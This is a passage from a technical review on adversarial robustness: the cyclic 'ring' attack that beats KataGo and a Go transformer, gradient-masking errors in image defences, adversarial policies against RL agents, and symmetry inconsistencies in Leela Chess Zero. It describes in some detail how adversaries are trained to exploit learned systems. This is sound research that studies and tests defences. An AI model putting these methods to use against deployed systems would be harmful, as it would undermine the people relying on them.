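The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from making the altered images on a copy of the network without CrossMax. CrossMax takes each class's score mainly from one layer, and that layer changes with the image, so the gradient gives little information about how to fool all the layers. A copy that averages the layers instead has useful gradients. Images that fool the copy often fool the real network too, which shows that CrossMax hid the weakness more than it removed it.

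Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one only 60% of the time.

An early version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous altered image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025) identified the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Fort also attacked a stronger version that uses all 54 layers and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That result is still less than half of the original claim and well below the 42.7% that adversarial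 training has reached. Nobody seems to have run the corrected attack on the three-network ensemble behind the 71.9% figure.

Fort adds that some successful attacks change what an image looks like. At a lecture, most of the audience also took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, though the demonstration used only two images and a short list of possible answers. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in some CIFAR-10 images, which supports Fort's point. But it cannot explain most of the drop, because adversarially trained networks face the same limit of 8/255 and keep over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

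### Checks for a real gain

If a network is really robust, its accuracy under attack falls little when the attack improves. Eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks near the top of Croce and Hein's list lost at most 4.6 points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaced their original tests. By contrast, replacing AutoAttack with an adapted attack lowered the multi-resolution network's accuracy by 51 points.

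The table shows results from two of the usual checks for gradient masking, very large pixel changes and an adapted attack. It also compares AutoAttack with plain PGD, a simpler attack. If PGD does more damage, that suggests AutoAttack is failing.

| Check | Equivariant network | Visual-cortex front end | Multi-resolution network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches zero as ε grows | Not by ε = 0.10, where 12.5% remains | Yes | Nearly, with changes of up to 160/255 |
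| AutoAttack at least as strong as PGD | AutoAttack not run | No: 27.6% against 9.5% | No: 61.8% against 54.0% |
| Attack adapted to the design | None | PGD with averaged gradients | Noise averaged, CrossMax removed |
| Lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy at or near 8/255 | 52.4% | 9.5% | 10.9% |

The equivariant network should be the easiest of the three to test because it has no random component. Besides running AutoAttack, researchers could divide its class scores by a constant before running PGD, and test it on attack images made using the adversarially trained network.

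## Go programs with a transformer in place of a convolutional network

Attacks on Go programs don't need gradients from the target, so masked gradients cannot make a program falsely look robust. The best Go programs play better than any professional, yet they share a weakness that amateurs can learn to exploit. For years all these programs used convolutional networks, so convolution was a plausible cause. Replacing it with attention did not remove the weakness, although combining the two may reduce it.

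### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

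KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the probability of each possible next move and who will win. The search plays out the likelier moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and concentrates on the lines that look best. Each position examined counts as one visit. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes training as a loop. KataGo plays against itself using the search, which makes it stronger than the network alone, and the network then learns to predict those stronger moves and the winners of the games.

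A layer of 3 × 3 filters moves information by only one point, so a signal needs 18 such layers to cross the board. Wu therefore added steps to KataGo's network that summarise the whole board within a single layer, which made it much stronger. These summaries give the network global information, but they don't show which stones belong to which group.

### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights. The adversary started from random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo, and it faced stronger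 versions with more search as it improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game at a point when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, a new adversary found the cyclic attack. The diagram illustrates this attack on a small scale, with X for KataGo's stones, O for the adversary's and dots for empty points.

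```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X .
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

KataGo's stones form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, and other adversary stones surround the ring. The ring has one liberty, on the right, and the inner group has one, in the centre. If KataGo moves first, it can save the ring by playing in the centre and capturing the inner group. If the adversary moves first, it plays on the right and captures all 16 stones of the ring.

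KataGo would not miss a capture this close, but in the real games the ring is much larger and the race to fill liberties takes many moves. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the liberties one at a time. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Until then, search helps little because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions at the end of each line, and those evaluations are wrong too.

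The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the rule about passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so search is not a practical defence. KataGo also averages its move predictions over the board's rotations and reflections by default, but this did not prevent the attack either.

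This adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. It must therefore be winning by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 10% to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, depending on the estimate.

Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat, especially since its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the attack from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo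 bot on a public server, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

### A counting rule that fails on rings

All these programs used convolutional networks or, in the case of closed-source ones such as FineArt, probably did. Wu proposed an explanation based on convolution in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network can count a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone. Each stone receives a count from the neighbour on one side, adds its own liberties, and passes the total to the neighbour on the other side. For a chain of stones numbered from left to right, let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let rₜ(i) be the count that has reached stone i from the left after t layers. Then

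rₜ₊₁(i) = ℓᵢ₋₁ + rₜ(i − 1).

In an open chain, the messages start at one end and stop at the other, so adding the counts from both directions to a stone's own liberties gives about the right total. This also works for groups that branch. A ring has no end, so the messages keep circulating and add the same liberties on every lap.

The ring in the diagram has 16 stones and one liberty. After 80 layers, roughly the number in the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, each message has gone around the ring five times. A stone with no liberty of its own would therefore receive a count of 5 from each side, for a total of 10, when the group has only 1 liberty. A network that used this rule would treat a group about to be captured as if it were in no immediate danger.

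The correct rule is to count each distinct empty point around the group once. That requires keeping track of which points have already been counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that the simple rule works in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to replace it. The network can handle small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

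In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing as lightvector, had earlier compared the rule to walking along a group in every direction until it ends. He had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a few years before and found that both had great trouble with rings.

Edited positions provide the best evidence that the ring itself matters. Breaking the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed strongly. KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions showed changes in the same channels.

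These observations establish what triggers the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes, or that convolution is to blame. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which combines convolution with a shortage of examples. He had no idea whether a transformer would do better. In the more recent interview with Go Magic, he says people are not sure why networks make this mistake, and he adds a second rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is genuine from the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two of them, the stones around the eye are normally not all connected, so the opponent can capture some of those stones and fill the eye. When the group forms a ring, the stones are connected around the ring, so the eye may be genuine.

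### A vision transformer trained by self-play

A transformer could in principle avoid the counting problem, because attention could gather a group's liberties in one step instead of passing a count from stone to stone. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a 16-layer vision transformer in place of a convolutional network, using a recipe close to KataGo's. The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it could not have acquired the weakness by imitating a convolutional program.

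Training took 563 GPU-days. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of computation per move, but search made up for much of this. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, based on matches against KataGo, games on a public server, and three games against professionals, two of which it won. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting.

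The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After Tseng and colleagues continued its training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games, even though the transformer was using 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but tended to build smaller groups inside them and leave little open space on the board. A human expert could copy this version of the attack too. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so the flaw is not limited to very long rings.

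The gap between 2.5% and 78% shows that, as with adversarial images, a low transfer rate does not mean the target is robust. The two figures are for different amounts of search, but more search normally makes a program harder to beat, so this difference cannot explain the rise. Part of the rise must come from the retraining.

### What the transformer test rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional architectures are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment rules out the strongest form of the hypothesis, that only convolutional networks fail on rings. Convolution could still make the failure worse, or the two kinds of network could fail for partly different reasons.

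Testing whether convolution makes the vulnerability worse would require attacking a transformer and a convolutional network of equal strength with equal effort. The existing figures come from very unequal conditions. KataGo's network had nearly 40 times as much training as the transformer. KataGo still lost 82% of its games to its own adversary at 1 million visits, about 15 times as many as the transformer used, but that adversary had trained for much longer than the transformer's adversary, so the result doesn't show that the transformer is more robust. Retraining an existing adversary to attack the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, a large share of the compute used to train the transformer itself. Training an adversary from scratch would have taken several times the transformer's training compute.

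Tseng and colleagues also tested only one transformer, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one, or some other architecture, might evaluate rings correctly. The new adversary started from one that already used the cyclic attack, so the test shows that the attack works on the transformer, but not that rings are its weakest point. A different starting point might have led to a different attack.

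The result does not address the other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are rare in self-play. They are rare whichever network is playing, so training rewards learning the correct rule as little in a transformer as in a convolutional network. Attention allows a global count, but a transformer can also learn to attend mainly to neighbouring points and pass counts along a group, which would fail on a ring in the same way.

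Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, because neither side knows how to exploit them. Both KataGo and the transformer trained through self-play, so comparing them cannot test this idea.

### Mixing convolution and attention

Another experiment provides some evidence on self-play and a result more favourable to attention. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had a transformer block in place of every third convolutional block after the first.

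They then took 24 positions from games between KataGo and the cyclic adversary, each with a ring already on the board, and let the adversary play 30 games from each. The ownership error in the table measures how well a network predicts who will end up controlling each point, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Network | Ownership error (mean square) | Lost to the adversary | Won against four KataGo networks |
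|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.44% | 53.60% |
| Hybrid | 1.07 | 23.91% | 60.90% |

The hybrid loses about a third as often to the adversary and plays better in ordinary games. The two networks have the same training data and number of blocks, so this comparison is the best evidence that architecture affects how a Go program handles rings.

A network that predicted 0 for every point, favoring neither player, would have an ownership error of about 1. The convolutional network's error of 2.58 means that it often predicts the wrong owner with high confidence in these positions. The hybrid's error is lower, at 1.07, but still no better on average than predicting 0 everywhere. The hybrid does get some of the positions right.

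The attack was also fixed, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and was not retrained against the hybrid. Before retraining, the same adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the pure transformer. The two tests are not equivalent, because the hybrid's games began with a ring on the board, while the adversary had to create one against the transformer. Still, the hybrid's 23.91% is a lower limit on how often a determined attacker would win, and the gap between the two networks could shrink or disappear if each faced an adversary trained against it.

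Depth may also explain part of the gap. Ten convolutional blocks contain about 20 layers of small filters, which is barely enough to carry a signal across the board and too few to carry it around a large ring and back. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a network with only six blocks cannot use information from the whole board and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger. A single transformer block removes this limit. Adding attention to a 40-block network, which already has more than enough layers, might help much less.

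The convolutional network in this experiment misjudged rings badly even though it never trained by self-play. The weakness therefore requires neither self-play nor convolution. Large rings hardly ever occur in either human games or self-play games, so a shortage of examples is the most plausible cause that all these programs share.

Networks with more attention did not consistently play better. Ju and colleagues trained several six-block networks by self-play on a 9 × 9 board and matched them against KataGo. A purely convolutional network won 54.60% of its games, a pure transformer 39.85%, and the best hybrid 60.80%. A hybrid with four convolutional blocks between two transformer blocks won 43.90%. Local patterns evidently matter a great deal in Go, and a network plays best if it extracts them before relating distant parts of the board. The researchers tested only two networks against the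 cyclic adversary, so it is unknown whether the networks would rank in the same order for robustness to cyclic attacks.

### Adversarial training of the same programs

In December 2022, KataGo's public training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, which should help if the problem is that such examples are rare. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 visits. But after 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

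Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo for nine rounds. The table gives the win rate of the best cyclic adversary against each program.

| Program | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
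| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of training on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | About 17 months of training on ring positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo, nine rounds | Repeated training against new adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | No convolution | – | 78% |

At 65,536 visits, all three adversarially trained programs did better than the transformer. They had also received far more non-adversarial training, so the table does not show that adversarial training is the better defence, but it gives no reason to prefer changing the architecture.

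The first two rows show how uncertain these win rates are. The later network had more training on rings but lost more often. The extra training is unlikely to have weakened it. More likely, the second adversary was better than the first, and the December 2023 network is weaker than the 27% win rate against it suggests. Every win rate in the table is a lower limit on how often the best possible adversary would win.

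The nine-round defence shows the limits of learning from examples alone. After each round, the program could beat almost every earlier adversary with at least 16 visits, but it lost again to a slightly different ring. The rings varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human, because the answer is always to capture the inner group in time. The networks seem to have learned many separate cases without learning the principle that connects them.

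To check that the final adversary was not a special case, Tseng and colleagues trained another from an early version that did not yet use the cyclic attack. The new adversary also found a cyclic attack, and won 81% of its games against the defended program at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into that program. At 4,096 visits the adversary won only 4%, so the defence had made the program harder to beat when it searched more. The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play, and at equal search the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended one. Adversarially trained image classifiers show a similar loss of clean accuracy.

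Removing one weakness can also leave another open. A different adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to sacrifice two stones for a recapture that was illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier position. One of the network's inputs marks such illegal moves, so the network had the information it needed. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

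### KataGo's own transformers

Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than a convolutional network at equal search, but that is no longer true of transformers in Go. KataGo released its own transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the strongest of them gives significantly better analysis than the previous network with the same number of visits and at nearly the same speed. It also reports that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

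That is a gain in average-case performance, and the announcement does not mention rings. In an interview with Go Magic earlier in 2026, before the release, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it had trained on many more of them. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the number of groups can combine in so many ways that some configurations will always be missing from the training data.

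No one seems to have published a test of the new transformers against a cyclic adversary trained to beat them. Such a test would avoid the main flaw of the 2024 experiment, since a strong transformer and a strong convolutional network are now both available. It would still have to account for training data, because if the new networks learned from games that include KataGo's ring positions, good results on rings could come from those examples and not from attention. The clearest comparison would be to train both architectures on the same games, with and without the ring positions, and then train an adversary against each of the four networks with the same training budget.

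## Symmetry and network type in reinforcement learning policies

Go programs such as KataGo learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers use the same approach to train networks to play video games and control robots. Many of these tasks have symmetries that designers can build into the network, which often makes learning faster. Almost no one has tested whether this also makes the system harder to attack. Most studies of symmetry don't test attacks, while research on attacks has mainly varied the training algorithm.

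### The mirrored cart-pole

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. In the standard cart-pole task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Mirroring the scene changes the sign of all four and swaps the two actions, so if pushing right is best in one state, pushing left is best in the mirrored state.

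This works because mirroring preserves both the rewards R and the probabilities P of reaching each next state s′:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a),  P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a).

An equivariant policy satisfies π(ga | gs) = π(a | s). van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build this in by replacing each layer's weight matrix W with an average over the group,

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

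where L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g its output. Suppose a layer scores the two actions using only the pole's angle θ, which is positive when the pole leans right:

right: 5θ + 0.8,  left: −θ.

At θ = −0.1 the pole leans left, but pushing right scores 0.3 and pushing left only 0.1. Averaging the layer with its mirror image gives

right: 3θ + 0.4,  left: −3θ + 0.4.

Now left scores higher than right at θ = −0.1, by 0.7 to 0.1, and the two scores swap at θ = 0.1. Training can change the numbers 3 and 0.4, but it cannot break the symmetry.

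These networks learned faster than ordinary ones of comparable size on cart-pole, on a grid world where the agent chases prey, and on the Atari game Pong. On Pong they also beat two methods that gave an ordinary network mirrored data. The difference was much smaller on Breakout, another Atari game. The Pong runs stopped after 15 million frames, while a typical run lasts 50 to 200 million, so the Pong results reflect early learning more than final skill.

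All these results concern average return, the total reward a policy collects under ordinary conditions. Most later work also aims to improve ordinary performance. The literature review in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) describes equivariance as a way to learn from fewer samples and perform better. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) explains that the gain arises because whatever the network learns about the value of one state applies at once to every transformed copy of it.

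A symmetric policy also shares mistakes between mirrored states. As with invariant image classifiers, a change that fools the policy in one state has a mirrored counterpart that fools it in the other, so symmetry alone does not make the policy less vulnerable.

### Keeping the symmetry through a search

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment and uses it to search ahead before acting. Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) prove in *Equivariant MuZero* that if the program's networks are symmetric, the moves it chooses through this search are symmetric too. The search keeps a visit count and a value estimate for each action it considers, and all of these start at zero, which is symmetric. Each step chooses an action using only these numbers and the networks' outputs, so rotating the maze rotates the action, and the updated numbers remain symmetric. By induction,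 the final choice is also symmetric. The program must break ties at random, because a fixed rule such as "prefer up" would not rotate with the maze.

Deac and colleagues trained the program on five mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. It collected the same average reward on rotated copies of the mazes as on the originals, while ordinary MuZero did much worse on the copies. The gap shrank when all the programs trained on at least 20 times as many mazes, so here the architecture mostly made up for missing data. On Chaser, a similar game with larger mazes, the programs trained on 500 mazes, and a version with one asymmetric component still did best.

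An attacker who could only rotate the maze in 90-degree steps would gain nothing against the fully symmetric program. Deac and colleagues did not test any other kind of attack.

### Attacks on what a policy observes

According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes to a policy's observations are among the most studied attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied FGSM to the screen images of four Atari games. In many cases, an ℓ∞ change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, too small for an ordinary image file to record, cut the policy's return by half or more. At the same value of ε, the parameter that sets the size of the change, ℓ1 attacks did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. In Pong, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

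*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that FGSM was orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong. It also showed that an attacker can be more efficient by using the policy's value estimates to choose when to interfere. This choice of timing has no equivalent in attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier's decision on one image does not affect which image comes next.

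Huang and colleagues compared three training algorithms and found policies trained with DQN the most vulnerable. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one, while the other two, TRPO and A3C, learn action probabilities directly. Their attack, FGSM, takes only one step, so a stronger attack might change this ranking. More importantly, all the policies used the same convolutional network, so the experiment cannot show how architecture affects robustness. Later experiments still rarely vary the architecture. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks Atari policies trained with four algorithms, all using the same design of two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units.

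### Opponents trained to beat a policy

An attacker often has no access to a policy's inputs but can act in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in two-player contests between simulated robots. The victims had learned through self-play. The attacker trained a new opponent against a frozen victim and saw only the victim's actions. This took less than 3% of the victim's training time.

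In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial one won 86%, although it only lay on the ground in contorted positions and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value, the runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, much as an altered image fools a classifier.

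Hiding the opponent from the runner is a crude architectural defence, since what a network can observe is a design decision. But it made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The modified runner also faced only an adversary trained against the original runner. A new adversary could still learn to physically block it.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but new adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had before retraining. They won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. This resembles the successive rounds of cyclic attacks on KataGo, except that here retraining did seem to remove the original kind of confusion.

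The victims used two types of network, but comparing them does not show how network type affects robustness, because the type changes with the task. The runner used a plain fully connected network, and the victims in the other contests used LSTMs, which carry a memory of earlier observations. A result about input size has the same problem. Adversaries did worse in sumo matches between four-legged robots, where they controlled 15 of the numbers the victim observed, than between humanoids, where they controlled 24. This fits the idea that attacks are easier when the adversary controls more of these numbers, but a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

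*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier research as showing that an attack on an LSTM policy adapts quickly to a fully connected one. If so, the two network types share weak points, but they may not be equally weak. The paper does not test transfer between victims and leaves this to future work.

### Policies with limited sensitivity

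Networks with a small Lipschitz constant provide the clearest evidence that a policy's architecture affects its robustness to attack. The argument is the same as for images, with action scores in place of class scores. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) found that small Lipschitz bounds made policies significantly more robust to disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks. Robustness trades off against performance, and more expressive layers with tighter bounds gave finer control over this trade-off than rescaling each layer's weights. It is still an open question whether such networks could replace adversarial training.

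*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) defines a policy's robust radius in a state as the largest ℓ∞ change to the observation that never alters its action. If this radius exceeds the attacker's budget in every state, the attack costs the policy nothing. If not, the damage can build up, because one wrong action leads to states the policy would otherwise have avoided. The paper bounds the total loss by a measure of how much the attack changes the action probabilities, multiplied by

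√2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the multiplier is about 14,000 times the largest single reward, so the bound is informative only when an attack barely changes the policy's behaviour.

No comparable evidence seems to exist for symmetry. The experiments on equivariant policies described here measure learning speed, average return or generalisation, and none appears to attack an equivariant policy and an ordinary one under the same conditions. The closest work is on noise. *EquiForm* (2026) studies robot policies that rotate each point cloud to a standard orientation before acting, and analyses how sensor noise disrupts this step and breaks the symmetry. Rotation-invariant classifiers of point clouds had a similar weakness. An attacker could presumably do more damage than noise by targeting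 the points that determine the orientation, but this is an untested guess.

A fair test would not be difficult. It would train equivariant and non-equivariant policies to the same average return, attack their observations with an iterative method at several budgets, and then train a new adversarial opponent against each. Matching the return matters because equivariant policies learn faster, so after equal training they might do better under attack just because they are better at the task.

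### When the task is not symmetric

A steady wind breaks the cart-pole's symmetry. If the wind blows to the right strongly enough, the pole falls to the right whether it leans slightly left or slightly right at the start. In both cases, the policy should push the cart right to keep it under the pole.

An exactly symmetric policy cannot always push right, even when that is correct in both states. If it pushes right with probability p when the pole leans right, it must push left with probability p when the pole leans left, so it pushes right in that state with probability 1 − p. When the two states are equally common, it is correct half the time whatever p is. If the pole leans right 80% of the time, p = 1 gives the best average, 80%, but the policy is then always wrong when the pole leans left. Choosing p = 0.5 raises the worst case to 50% but lowers the average to 50%. With p = 1, an attacker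 who could nudge the pole before the policy acts would make it lean left, where an ordinary network could still push right.

The problem is that the policy does not observe the wind. If wind speed is one of its inputs, mirroring the scene also reverses the wind. The mirror image of "leaning left, wind to the right" is then "leaning right, wind to the left", and a symmetric policy can correctly push right in the first state and left in the second.

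Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) name these situations in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. Built-in symmetry is correct where the task shares it. It is incorrect where a state and its transformed copy both occur but their correct answers are not related by the symmetry, as with the unobserved wind. It is extrinsic where the transformed copy never occurs, as when the policy observes a wind that always blows to the right. The same network's symmetry can be correct in one part of a task, incorrect in another and extrinsic in a third.

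They also derived the lowest possible error when the symmetry is incorrect. An invariant classifier must give all the data in an orbit the same label, so at best it is right only about the data with the most common label. They tested the limit on a robot policy that learned by imitation and was equivariant to a left-right flip. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, which is still correct after a flip. The other was to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, and a flip swaps those directions. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the policy's success rate cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.5c. Its measured success rate stayed close to that limit, while an ordinary convolutional network did about equally well at every mixture.

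The effect of extrinsic symmetry is harder to predict. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) concluded that it may help learning, whereas incorrect symmetry necessarily harms it. But Wang and colleagues also found a case where extrinsic symmetry was harmful. They coloured the two sides of the robot's workspace different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The symmetric policy could now tell left from right, but only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

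### Symmetry that fails in a few places

Real environments often break a symmetry only locally. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied a grid world in which the policy observes its own position and the goal but not the obstacles. Like the unobserved wind, an obstacle breaks the symmetry because it blocks one move while the rotated versions of that move stay free.

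The resulting error can spread. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action partly from the estimated value of the state it leads to, so a mistake beside one obstacle enters the estimates for every path that passes there. Chang and colleagues prove that the error in the optimal values is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest value anywhere of

ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P.

Here ε_R and ε_P measure how much the real rewards and next-state probabilities differ from their averages over the symmetry group, and V_max is the largest possible value. The bound is very loose. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an obstacle blocks one of four equivalent moves. Then ε_P is 0.75 at the blocked move and the bound is almost 15,000, even though no two values can differ by more than 200. The theorem describes how errors spread, but measuring the harm they do requires experiments.

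In those experiments, the strictly equivariant policy learned well without obstacles but deteriorated much faster than the others as the number of obstacles grew. On a simulated swimmer, whose symmetry is nearly exact, it was among the best. On a robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, collisions and joint limits break the symmetry, and both strictly and approximately equivariant policies became unstable or collapsed.

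Their remedy trains two networks to predict what happens next, only one of which has to respect the symmetry. Where their predictions differ strongly, an ordinary policy takes over. This version did well at every number of obstacles, but the obstacles were fixed in advance and the scores are average returns. An adversary who could place obstacles would look for spots where the two networks still agree but the symmetric policy is wrong.

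### Chess positions that should have equal values

Board games allow a direct check for missing symmetry. In chess, only pawns and castling depend on the board's orientation, so rotating or mirroring a position without them does not change who should win. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that combines a neural network with a tree search. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights and compared Leela's evaluation of each position with its evaluations of the seven rotated and mirrored versions. Evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

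For 20.2% of the positions, the largest difference exceeded 0.05. It exceeded 0.5 for only 0.09%, or about 180 positions, but these are severe errors. In one published example, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Even a novice can tell that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong.

An attacker can find such positions more often than by chance. Fluri and colleagues searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most inconsistent positions. They ran it against a version of Leela that searched four times as many positions per evaluation, and each run of the algorithm covered 50,000 boards.

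| Search method | Difference over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, three runs | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small inconsistencies and many more large ones. Counting only differences over 0.05 would have made the adversarial search look useless.

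The chess program Stockfish was also inconsistent, both with a neural network and with an evaluation function written by human experts. With each version set to match Leela's playing strength, turning or mirroring the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions with the network and 0.4% with the handwritten function. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength, so the gap between these rates may have little to do with the network.

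An equivariant network would remove this kind of error by construction if the search also preserved the symmetry. The proof for Equivariant MuZero suggests that a tree search like Leela's can preserve it if ties are broken at random. Two searches of equivalent positions could still differ by chance, but the search would not favour either orientation.

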